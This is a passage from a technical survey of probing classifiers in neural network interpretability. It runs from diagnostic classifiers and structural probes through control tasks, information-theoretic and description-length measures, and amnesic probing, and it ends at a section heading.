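| 3 | −1 | 6 |
| ) | −1 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | −1 |
| ) | −1 | −1 |

Both procedures give the right answer, −1, so the output does not show which one the network follows. But the intermediate values differ. After the 3, for example, a network that follows the recursive procedure should hold −1, and one that follows the cumulative procedure should hold 6.

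Hupkes and colleagues trained linear probes, which they called diagnostic classifiers, to predict each series of values from the hidden activations after every symbol. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the predictions correlated with the cumulative values at r = 0.95 and with the recursive ones at r = 0.52. Another probe predicted the mode correctly 93 per cent of the time on expressions of that length and almost perfectly on expressions with up to five numbers. The researchers concluded that the network roughly followed the cumulative strategy.

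They had first tried to read single units, with less success. Two units changed sharply whenever the mode changed, but one of them was only very weakly connected to the output.

This was the closest probing came to identifying an algorithm. A procedure predicts a sequence of values, so it can be wrong in many more places than a label such as "noun". Servan-Schreiber and colleagues had also compared a network's activations with the states of a known procedure, but they had no rival procedure to compare it with.

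The cumulative strategy also matched the network's behavior only approximately. The probe for the running total did very well on expressions whose brackets nest to the left, like ( ( 5 − 2 ) + 3 ), and poorly on those that nest to the right, like ( 5 − ( 2 + 3 ) ). Under the cumulative strategy, right-nesting expressions should if anything be easier, because their brackets all close after the last number and the procedure never needs an earlier mode. The network itself made larger errors on these expressions, and its predicted totals changed gradually where the procedure's total jumps.

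The method also required the researchers to think of the candidate strategies themselves, and the better of two could still be wrong. They assumed that if a probe could decode a value, the network had computed it and was using it, but they didn't change the value to see whether the answer changed. The probes showed which values were present after each symbol, but not how the weights turned one value into the next.

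In the same study, Hupkes and colleagues did trace those steps in a much simpler network. It had two units, and its designers had built it to combine the parts of an expression recursively, bracket by bracket. They could plot how its weights moved each number, added the parts together and squeezed the sum back into range. They could not do this for the recurrent network, because its 15 units interacted in more complicated ways and nobody had fixed the order of its operations.

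### The distance between words in a parse tree

A single label cannot capture the grammatical structure of a sentence. A dependency tree links every word except one, the root, to the word it depends on. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", "store" is next to "was" but four links away from it in the tree, while "chef" is only one link away. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) tested whether language models represent whole trees of this kind.

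Their probe is a matrix B, which maps each word's activations h to a new point Bh. For words i and j in a sentence, the predicted distance is

d_B(i,j)² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ (B(hᵢ − hⱼ)),

which is the squared distance between the two new points. Training chooses B to minimise

Σ (1/|s|²) · Σ | d_T(i,j) − d_B(i,j)² |,

where d_T(i,j) is the number of links between the words in the tree. The inner sum runs over all pairs of words in a sentence and the outer one over sentences, and |s| is the number of words in the sentence. The same B has to work for every sentence.

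Hewitt and Manning used squared distances because they worked better in practice, possibly for a geometric reason. If a word is linked to three others, each pair of those three is two links apart. With ordinary distances, the central word would have to be halfway between every pair, which is impossible for three separate points. With squared distances, the central word can be at zero and each outer word one step along its own axis, so every pair of outer words is at a squared distance of 1 + 1 = 2. The same construction, with one axis per link, works for any tree.

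The recovered tree is the set of links that joins all the words with the smallest total predicted distance. A second probe of the same kind predicts a word's depth, the number of links between it and the root, from the squared length of Bh. Hewitt and Manning probed the recurrent language model ELMo and two sizes of Google's BERT, using newspaper sentences that linguists had already parsed.

| What the probe received | Links correct | Root correct |
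|---|---|---|
| Nothing (each word linked to the next) | 48.9% | 2.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8% | 54.3% |
| The same vectors after an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8% | 64.4% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 88.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 89.4% |

The untrained layer is the most useful comparison for ELMo, because it is the same size and mixes information between words but hasn't learned anything. Training raised the share of correct links from 59.8 to 77.0 per cent. Hewitt and Manning did not report results for an untrained BERT, so it is harder to say how much of BERT's score came from training.

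They also restricted B to fewer dimensions and found that 64 or 128 were enough, out of 768 or 1,024, so the part of activation space that matches the tree is small. In *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the work, Hewitt added more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The resulting trees had mistakes that no parser would make, such as linking "the" to a verb, but the subject and its verb stayed close together.

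Later studies changed the design of the probe. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) reports better results than the linear version in all six languages it covers, with no more parameters, so a linear map may miss some of the structure. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) points out that distances alone cannot express the type of relation between two words or which word depends on the other, so its probe also uses the direction from one word to the other. According to *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025), it was still unclear whether such probes find abstract grammar or rely on simpler cues, such as how close two words are in the sentence.

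### What researchers inferred from a score

Belinkov quotes studies that took a probe's high score as a sign that the representation was good, that the network stored the property in readable form, or that the property could be extracted, often without defining these terms. Hupkes and colleagues went further, taking high accuracy to indicate that the network computes the information.

They also wrote that low accuracy suggests the information is absent from the hidden activations. Adi and colleagues, a little more careful, reasoned that if no classifier can learn to predict a property from a vector, then the vector does not encode the property, or at least not in a form that suits how people are likely to use the vector.

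In the arithmetic network, the output was a weighted sum of the hidden activations, so Hupkes and colleagues thought it reasonable to expect that a linear classifier could predict whatever the network had computed. They warned that a more complex probe might infer features that the network does not use. A linear probe can also find unused features, though many readers took the warning to mean that it reveals what the network uses. The argument for linear probes has some force in other networks too, since the next layer usually begins by taking weighted sums and can immediately use any property that one weighted sum picks out. But in the toy network for "both", a weighted sum could pick out "at least one input is on", and the output did not depend on that property.

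Belinkov writes that early researchers largely assumed that the network uses what a probe finds. Hewitt's post makes the narrower claim that a probe shows only whether a model encodes a property in a way that this particular probe can extract, although a researcher may want to know whether the model has learned the property.

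## 2018 to 2020: what a high probe score measures

Belinkov asks whether 87.8 per cent is a high accuracy for a probe predicting a property, and what to compare it with. Always guessing the most common label gives a lower limit, and a probe that receives word vectors without context gives a stricter one. For an upper limit, researchers have used human accuracy, the best published result, or a separate network that predicts the property directly from the input. A score well above the lower limits could still come from the network or from the probe itself, and from 2018 on researchers tried to separate the two contributions.

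### Probing networks before training

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, turned sentences into vectors with several kinds of network and probed the vectors for ten properties. They trained each kind of network in seven ways, and also tested it with random weights. Their probes were nonlinear and learned each property from 100,000 sentences. These are the results on five of the ten tasks for one recurrent network, before training and after it had learned to translate English into French:

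| Property | Most common label | Averaged word vectors | Untrained network | Translation network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 0.5% | 91.6% | 88.8% | 58.3% |
| Depth of the parse tree | 17.9% | 37.1% | 46.2% | 51.7% |
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0% | 89.1% | 89.2% | 89.5% |
| Singular or plural subject | 50.0% | 82.1% | 85.8% | 90.3% |
| Whether someone swapped one word for another | 50.0% | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.2% |

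For tense, a probe score of 87.8 per cent would be far better than guessing but slightly worse than the score from an untrained network. Training improved the scores for tree depth and subject number, made no difference to the score for swapped words, and made the words of the sentence much harder to recover.

The swapped words are the strangest case, because averaged word vectors do little better than chance on them. Conneau and colleagues concluded that something in the network's design must help, but they could not say what. In a preliminary comparison, the probe on the untrained network classified 83 per cent of the sentences as altered, though only about half were. People erred the other way, judging 62 per cent to be original.

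These networks were not completely untrained, since their inputs were word vectors that an algorithm had already learned from a large body of text. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, randomised the word vectors too. They probed for part of speech, again with a nonlinear probe, and varied the number of labelled sentences it could learn from. These are the scores for the first recurrent layer:

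| Share of the labelled sentences | Each word's most common tag | Untrained network | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9% | 93.7% | 96.7% |
| 10% | 88.6% | 90.5% | 96.0% |
| 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |

When the probe is trained on all the labels, training the network on 63 million sentences seems to raise the probe's score by only three points. With 1 per cent of the labels, the gain is twenty points, and the probe on the untrained network scores below the simple rule of giving each word its most common tag. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe on the untrained network was recognising a word's neighbours and memorising which combinations go with which tags, which takes many examples. To check this, they trained probes to identify a nearby word from a hidden state, and these did better on the untrained networks than on any trained one.

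Random layers keep so much of their input because mixing numbers at random rarely destroys them. Take a layer that computes h = Wx, where W is a square matrix of random weights. Such a matrix almost always has an inverse, so x = W⁻¹h, and for any list of probe weights v

v · x = v · (W⁻¹h) = ((W⁻¹)ᵀv) · h.

Every weighted sum of the inputs is therefore also a weighted sum of the activations, so a linear probe on h can do whatever a linear probe on x can. Layers in practice also apply a nonlinear function, but different inputs still tend to produce different activations. A recurrent layer also mixes in the preceding words, so a probe can find information about them even in an untrained network. Training changes the weights only to reduce the error on the network's own task, so details that don't help with that task can become hard to read from the activations, as the words of the sentence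 did in the translation network.

### Labels that only memorising can predict

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, directly measured how much a probe could memorise. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it occurred. If "the" draws "verb", for example, then "verb" is the right answer for both occurrences of "the" in "the dog chased the cat". Grammatical information doesn't help predict these labels. A probe has to recognise each word from its activations and memorise its label, so it can only guess on words that were missing from its training data. The labels are as meaningless as Bullinaria's random groups, but Hewitt and Liang scored the probe on new sentences, in which most of the words had appeared in the training data.

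They called this a control task, and defined a probe's selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe that gets 97 of 100 real tags right and 71 of 100 random ones has a selectivity of 26 points. If it gets 93 of the random ones right, its selectivity is only 4 points, and its score of 97 on the real tags is weaker evidence about the layer, because the probe could have learned a great deal without using grammatical features. This measure is unrelated to the selectivity of a unit for a class.

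Those are close to the results for ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding the large hidden layer raised accuracy by a tenth of a point on the real task and by more than 21 points on the random one. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the usual probes were far larger than necessary. Dropout, the most popular way of constraining a probe, did not reliably help. Even the linear probe memorised a lot, presumably because a few common words make up much of any text.

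The choice of probe was less clear on a harder task, which was to find the word that each word depends on. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary was randomly assigned to depend on itself, on the first word of the sentence or on the last. A probe with one hidden layer got 92.3 per cent of the real links right and 93.0 per cent of the random ones. A simpler probe, which multiplies the activations of the two words together, got 89.0 and 82.4 per cent. The simpler probe was more selective but 3.3 points less accurate on the real links, and Hewitt and Liang accept that a researcher might sometimes choose the less selective probe for this reason.

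Selectivity can also reverse the ranking of two layers. With a linear probe, ELMo's layers gave these results for part of speech:

| What the probe received | Accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo's word vectors after an untrained recurrent layer | 96.3% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 31.4 |

Several earlier studies had found layer 1 better for part of speech, and probes on it are more accurate. But this may be because layer 1 is closer to the word vectors, which makes it easier for a probe to recognise the word, and a word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech. Probes on layer 2 are also hardly more accurate than probes on the untrained layer, but their selectivity differs by nearly 11 points, which suggests that they rely on different things.

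Control tasks of this kind suit properties of single words, but Belinkov points out that it is less clear what to randomise for a property of a whole sentence. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions the assumption that only the probe can learn the random labels. Its method prompts the language model for answers instead of attaching a separate classifier. It scored 74.48 per cent on random part-of-speech labels, less than 20 points below its score on real ones. By that gap, it would have been the least selective method in the comparison, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite.

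### A layer cannot contain more than its input

Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a high score means that the layer encodes a property or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, replied that there is no difference between the two. They took probing to be an attempt to measure mutual information. For a property z and the activations f_l(x) at layer l,

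I(z; f_l(x)) = H(z) − H(z | f_l(x)),

where H(z) is the uncertainty about the property in bits, and H(z | f_l(x)) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. Nobody can compute the second term exactly, but a probe gives an estimate. Its average loss on new inputs, in bits, equals H(z | f_l(x)) plus a penalty for every way in which its probabilities differ from the true ones. The penalty is never negative, so

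I(z; f_l(x)) ≥ H(z) − (the probe's average loss).

For parts of speech in English, they estimated H(z) at 3.61 bits per word. Their probe on BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits, so by this estimate the activations contain at least 3.38 bits about the part of speech. A better probe would raise this lower bound, bringing it closer to the true amount, so researchers should use the strongest probe available, contrary to the usual advice to keep probes simple.

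The argument then turns on probing itself. As Alain and Bengio had pointed out, no layer can add information about the input, so

I(z; f_l(x)) ≤ I(z; x).

Activations keep all the information in a sentence if no two sentences produce the same activations, because one could then in principle work out the sentence from them. The small XOR network loses some information because two of its inputs produce the same activations. BERT turns a sentence into a long list of real numbers, and Pimentel and colleagues regard it as practically impossible for two sentences to produce exactly the same list. On that assumption, BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does.

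This left the statement "the layer contains z" with almost no content. It is true of every layer that gives different sentences different activations, even in an untrained network, and of every property z that the sentence determines, including Hewitt and Liang's random labels. A perfect probe would return the same number in all these cases, and that number would reflect English rather than the network.

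Pimentel and colleagues still thought that a score needs a baseline. They proposed comparing the activations with a version that a function has stripped of some information, for example by keeping only the word's identity. For each of eleven languages, they trained one probe on BERT's activations and another on ordinary word vectors, then compared the losses. BERT's activations gave more information about parts of speech than the word vectors did in only five languages, and the gain was at most 9 per cent of H(z). They gave more information about the type of grammatical link between two words in every language, but the gain was at most 12 per cent.

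According to the proof, BERT's activations contain at least as much information as word vectors, because one could recover the word from the activations and then look up its vector. Yet in Turkish, the loss was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with word vectors. The probes were deep networks, the best of 50 for each estimate, but after training on about 38,000 Turkish words they still missed some of the information in BERT's activations.

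The negative result is a good argument for the reply that Alain and Bengio had illustrated with their lion, that what matters is how easily a probe can extract a property. The next layer of a network has fixed weights and performs only a few operations on its input, so it cannot use information that only a deep network could decode. Pimentel and colleagues agreed that ease of extraction was the question to pursue and that simple probes may offer some insight into it, but they did not know how to define ease precisely. Counting a probe's layers would not work, because a single hidden layer can approximate practically any function if it is wide enough.

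They also objected to control tasks because selectivity penalises a probe for memorising well. Learning a language involves a lot of memorising, above all of words, so they saw no reason to treat memorising as a defect. The two kinds of control may differ little in practice. Belinkov writes that Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, showed that they are almost equivalent, both in theory and in experiments.

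### Measuring the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, defined ease by how few bits it takes to send the labels to a receiver who has only the activations. The sender has both the activations and the labels. If the sender and receiver share a trained probe, a label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a confident and correct probe makes the message short. But the receiver starts without a trained probe, so the message must also include the bits needed to get one.

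In their online code, the two sides train the probe as they go. They divide the n labels into blocks that end at positions t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n. The sender transmits the first block without a probe, at log₂ K bits per label for K possible labels. Both sides then train identical probes on that block, and the sender uses the probe to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat. The total length is

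L = t₁ · log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations), summed over i = 1 to S − 1,

where p_i is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels. Voita and Titov began with 0.1 per cent of the data and roughly doubled the amount each time.

Suppose we encode 100 labels of four kinds in blocks of 10, 30 and 60. The first block takes 10 × 2 = 20 bits. If a probe trained on those 10 labels gives each correct label in the next block a probability of 0.5, that block takes 30 bits. If a probe trained on the first 40 labels gives each correct label a probability of 0.9, the last block takes about 9 bits. The total is about 59 bits, compared with 200 without a probe. Now suppose a second property is harder to learn. After 10 labels, the probe still gives all four kinds equal probability, so the second block takes 60 bits. After 40, it gives each correct label a probability of 0.5, so the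 last block takes another 60 bits, for a total of 140. With thousands of labels, both probes might end up equally accurate, but the code for the second property would still be longer because its probe needed more labels to learn it.

Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo and to Hewitt and Liang's random labels, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each:

| Layer of ELMo | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random labels | Code length, real tags | Code length, random labels |
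|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real ones, because the random label depends only on the word, while the real tag of a word like "love" depends on the sentence. But the code for the random labels was 75 per cent longer, because the probe had to learn them one word at a time. The higher accuracy therefore doesn't show that the word vectors represent random labels better than grammar. Across ten probe designs, accuracy at this layer was higher for the random labels in eight, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

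A second version of the code includes the bits needed to send the probe itself, and prunes units that take more bits to send than they save. At layer 0, the probe's two hidden layers shrank to 33 and 49 units for the real tags, but only to 214 and 137 for the random labels. Hewitt and Liang had looked for a suitable probe size by hand.

Code length also separated trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy did. In another set of experiments, a probe for part of speech scored 97.8 per cent on ELMo's first layer, with a code length of 192 kilobits. On a version with random weights above the word vectors, it scored 95.7 per cent, with a code length of 294 kilobits. Code length was also more stable than accuracy. When the researchers changed only the random numbers used to start the probe's training, layers 1 and 2 swapped places in accuracy but not in code length.

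Layer 1 is the better layer for part of speech when measured by code length, but layer 2 was better when measured by selectivity. Code length measures how easily a probe can learn the real tags by any means, including recognising the word. Selectivity subtracts the ease of learning arbitrary labels for words. Doing the same subtraction with code lengths also puts layer 2 ahead, by 602 kilobits to 419. Which layer represents part of speech better therefore depends on whether recognising the word should count.

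Like accuracy, the measure also depends on the probe and the data set. One kind of probe might learn a property from a few examples while another needs thousands, and the rest of the network is neither kind of probe.

### The chosen property and the chosen data

Better scores do not help if the researcher has picked the wrong property. A probe needs labels, so the researcher must decide in advance what to look for. Belinkov notes that researchers usually choose properties that linguists have already annotated, often only in English. He mentions that Michael, Botha and Tenney tried to get around this problem in 2020 by letting an algorithm form its own categories within a broader property. Some of these categories matched known distinctions, such as whether a word refers to a person, and others were new.

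A small change in the labels can change what a probe appears to show. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on the moves of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white scored between 62 and 75 per cent, which looks like evidence that the network does not represent the board linearly. When researchers relabelled the same pieces as "mine" and "yours", linear probes reached 99 per cent in a middle layer.

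The data can also mislead, because a probe learns from a finite set of examples rather than from the property itself. In the tense task of Conneau and colleagues, a probe had to predict the tense of the main verb, and the training and test sentences had no main verbs in common. But in 95.2 per cent of the test sentences, the main verb had the same tense as most verbs in the sentence, so a probe that detected only the most common tense would do almost as well as one that found the main verb. That explains how averaged word vectors could score 89 per cent.

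An automatic parser produced the labels. One of the researchers checked 200 sentences and found that the parser had the tense right in only 85 per cent. If that estimate is accurate, a probe that was always right about the tense would have scored 85 per cent, so the probes that scored 89 per cent must have reproduced some of the parser's mistakes.

Results can also depend on which data set is used to represent the task. Lee and colleagues cite a set of word vectors that solved 75 per cent of the analogies ("a is to b as c is to what?") in one test but fewer than 30 per cent in a larger one. They propose that any claim about a linear representation should name the model, the layer, the feature and the data. Belinkov adds that researchers usually compare networks that differ in both design and training data, so it is hard to know which of these caused a difference in probe scores.

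### Controls in recent work

Most of these checks are now standard advice. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting a control task, comparing with random representations, using the simplest probe that will do, and considering description length. They also recommend reporting results from every layer, not just the best one, and repeating runs with different random seeds and data splits. Comparing probe scores cannot replace a test of whether the network uses the property, so they recommend that separately. Concern about powerful probes has, if anything, grown. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that a flexible enough mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to a causal model the researcher chose beforehand.

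Researchers have also adapted control tasks to problems other than memorising words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) concerns models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Its probes predict which hidden states from that reasoning will succeed when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore gives all the states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising the position. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, so that position still predicts the labels as well as before, but nothing else about a state does.

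The study scores each probe by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other. Both averages are more than half the difference between guessing and a perfect score, so position cannot account for most of what these probes detect.

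## 2018 to 2026: testing whether the network uses what a probe finds

A probe can pass every control without showing what the network does with the property. Belinkov explains that the network learns its own task first, and the probe then learns a different task from stored activations, without using the network's output. The probe's score would be the same if the later layers ignored the property, as in the toy network for "both".

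### Networks that have no use for the property

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, checked whether this happens in trained networks by making a property useless for the training task. Their networks read two sentences and judged whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The researchers selected the 69,652 of 392,702 training pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Tense cannot help with the task on these pairs because it never varies. They trained one network on these pairs and another on the same number of ordinary pairs, then probed both networks for tense, using sentences in the past and present tenses. They did the same for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object.

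These are the probe scores for a recurrent network that averages its hidden activations. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Property | Property varied in training | Property never varied |
|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Much of this came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. With random word vectors instead, the two scores for tense fell to 63.8 and 63.1 per cent, but they remained above chance and nearly equal.

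The researchers had sorted the sentences with a parser and some simple rules, which agreed with the standard tense labels only 89 per cent of the time, so some variation in tense probably remained. An experiment with artificial data avoided this problem. The networks had to decide whether two strings of a's and b's begin with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a "c" at a random place in half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. In smaller networks the probe did worse but the network did its task just as well, so training may not push a network with plenty of units to discard the "c".

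None of this shows that a network trained on ordinary sentences ignores tense. Finding out takes an intervention.

### Pushing activations towards the right answer

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, intervened on a recurrent language model with two layers of 650 units. They tested whether the model gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one when at least three words separated the subject from its verb. Linear probes of the kind Hupkes had used for arithmetic could predict from the activations whether the subject was singular or plural. In sentences where the model chose the wrong verb form, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, before any misleading noun had appeared, so the researchers intervened there.

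They stopped the model after the subject, let a probe predict the number of the verb, and moved the activations a little in the direction that reduced the probe's error. For a linear probe with weights w and the usual cross-entropy loss L, this step is

h ← h − η · ∂L/∂h = h + η · (z − p) · w,

where z is 1 for plural and 0 for singular, p is the probability the probe gives to plural, and η was 0.5. If the correct answer is plural and the probe gives it a probability of 0.3, the activations move by 0.35w. The model then read the rest of the sentence as usual.

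With this push, accuracy rose from 78.1 to 85.4 per cent on natural sentences and from 70.7 to 75.6 per cent on nonsense sentences with the same grammar. The second gain is better evidence because it amounts to 18 of 369 sentences, while the first amounts to only three of 41. The model's predictions for other words hardly changed. Probes also read the number more accurately at later words, including from parts of the model that the researchers had not directly changed.

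The push shows that the choice of verb depends on activations along the probe's direction, and Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that their probes had found features the model uses. Because the push depends on knowing the correct answer, it isn't a way to build a better language model.

### Removing a property

A push shows that the network can respond to a direction. To find out whether it needs a property, one can take the property away. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with a technique from *Null It Out* (2020), which describes it as a way of stripping protected attributes from activations. Train a linear probe with weights w, then multiply every activation vector by

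P = I − wwᵀ/|w|²,

where I is the identity matrix. This subtracts the part of h that lies along w and leaves the rest alone. Since w · Ph = 0 for every h, the probe now gives the same answer for every input.

One projection is rarely enough, because other directions often correlate with the same property. In the toy network for "both", h1 − h2 is a perfect probe for "at least one input is on". Projecting out that direction leaves (0,0) in place and moves (1,0) to (0.5, 0.5) and (2,1) to (1.5, 1.5). A second probe can still read the property from h1 + h2. The procedure therefore repeats, training a new probe after each projection and removing its direction, until no linear probe beats guessing the most common label.

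In the toy network, the second projection puts every input at (0,0). The output is then the same for all four inputs, so someone might wrongly conclude that the network had used "at least one". Had the first probe been h1 alone, one projection would have been enough and the output would not have changed. To guard against this mistake, Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions, and counted a property as used only if removing it did more damage. The comparison works here because removing any two independent directions from a two-unit layer leaves nothing, so removing random directions does just as much damage.

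They applied the method to the last layer of BERT, which has 768 units. Before any removal, the model predicted 94 per cent of words correctly. Its accuracy was this high because it could see the word it had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
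| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe identifies the start of a phrase far more often than guessing would, yet removing that information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was practically uncorrelated with the damage from removal. Six properties is a small sample, and Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that the damage is hard to compare between properties because the method removes 738 directions for one and 22 for another.

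The results also depend on the layer and on whether the word to be predicted is hidden from the model. When it was hidden, accuracy started at 57 per cent. Removing coarse part of speech lowered it to 33 per cent, while removing random directions lowered it only to 55. Accuracy fell most on particles, conjunctions and determiners. On conjunctions, for example, it fell from 78 to 4 per cent, but on nouns only from 43 to 34. In some sentences the model replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". For grammatical role, both kinds of removal left accuracy at 4.7 per cent, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model uses that property. Removing phrase boundaries from the middle layers did have some effect, so BERT may have finished using them before the last layer.

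Belinkov presents the two conclusions together. Giulianelli and colleagues found that probes can identify features a network uses, and Elazar and colleagues found that they do not always do so. These findings are compatible, and the studies' designs explain most of the difference. Giulianelli and colleagues studied one property, using a test that cannot be passed without it. Elazar and colleagues studied six properties and measured how well the network predicted words in general, which may depend very little on some of them. Even subject number would have looked unimportant by that measure, since the intervention in the earlier study barely affected ordinary predictions.

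### Removing too little or too much

Repeated projection can leave part of a property in place and can also remove other information. It removes only what a linear probe can detect, and Elazar and colleagues found that later layers recovered much of the property. After they removed coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers did only 6 to 13 points worse than usual.

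The opposite failure is more damaging to the method. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the BERT experiments and also tried two gentler methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between the average activation for that label and the average for all the others. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property. Each cell gives the share of words BERT predicted correctly after the property was removed, and then after the same number of random directions were removed.

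| Property | Repeated projection | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 8.7% / 4.7% | 79.5% / 94.0% | 86.8% / 93.7% |
| Part of speech, fine | 14.6% / 4.9% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 94.0% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 73.0% / 90.2% | 86.9% / 94.1% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

With repeated projection, removing random directions did more damage than removing grammatical role or fine part of speech, so the experiment gives no evidence that BERT uses either property. The gentler methods do give such evidence for all three properties, but the effects are smaller. Removing grammatical role causes a drop of 85 points with one method and 7 with another, so most of the 85 must have come from losing other information. Amnesic probing can therefore support a claim that a network uses a property, but the size of the drop is a poor measure of how much the network uses it.

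Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, found that a probe may choose the wrong direction. Suppose a layer has two units. The sign of the first encodes the property, and the network's answer depends only on the sign of the second. Four inputs give the values (1,1), (−1,−1), (3,−1) and (−3,1). A probe that uses only the first unit predicts the property perfectly, and the points nearest its boundary are 1 away. But many probes are trained to put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest points, and a boundary perpendicular to the direction (1,1) is about 1.41 away from all four. Such a probe therefore gives weight to the second unit, although this gains no accuracy. Projecting out (1,1) then moves the first two points to (0,0), where the second unit no longer has a sign. The network's accuracy falls, so it wrongly appears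 to have used the property.

Kumar and colleagues proved that such a slant arises whenever the task's own features predict the property for the inputs nearest the boundary. They then trained classifiers on data in which a certain property never varied, as in Ravichander's experiment, so the classifiers could not have learned to use it. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the property was the presence of words like "never". Repeated projection reduced this classifier to guessing if the property and the correct answer were correlated in the data used for removal. Two classifiers for tweets, where the property was the author's gender or race, fell below 60 per cent accuracy.

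Kumar and colleagues concluded from any drop in accuracy that the network used the property, whereas Elazar and colleagues also required the drop to be larger than the one caused by removing random directions. That requirement would not always prevent a false conclusion. Removing a few random directions takes little information from a large layer, while removing the directions found by a probe skewed toward the task's features takes out information the task needs.

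### A property that is both decodable and used

The objections are less serious when the task clearly requires the property and the removal has a well-matched control. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) met both conditions. BERT read sentences with the verb hidden, such as "The boy that holds the keys [...] to the movies", and had to prefer "goes" to "go". It does well on this task, so it must use the subject's number in some form. The paper tested whether BERT uses the form that a linear probe finds.

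BERT uses the information about number that probes find in the subject. When researchers removed from the subject's activations the directions that probes had found for nouns, BERT became worse at choosing the correct verb form. The more information about number the later layers lost, the worse it did. Probes trained on verbs found different directions, and removing those from the subject did no harm. Removing the noun directions at the position of the hidden verb did no harm either. The verb directions are a stricter control than random directions, because the researchers found them by the same procedure and for the same property.

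Removing grammatical number also showed when BERT uses it. Removing it from the subject hurt performance only up to layer 8, and removing it from the hidden verb hurt performance only after layer 9, so the information must have moved from the subject to the verb by then. Most of it moved indirectly. BERT passes information between words through a mechanism called attention. Cutting the attention from the hidden verb to the subject over a range of layers lowered performance by about 10 points, while preventing every word from attending to the subject lowered it by up to 40.

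Even here, the network does not use the subject's number in every layer where a probe can find it. A probe can read the number from the subject's activations almost perfectly in all layers, but removing it from those activations in the last few layers no longer makes any difference.

### Copying activations from another run

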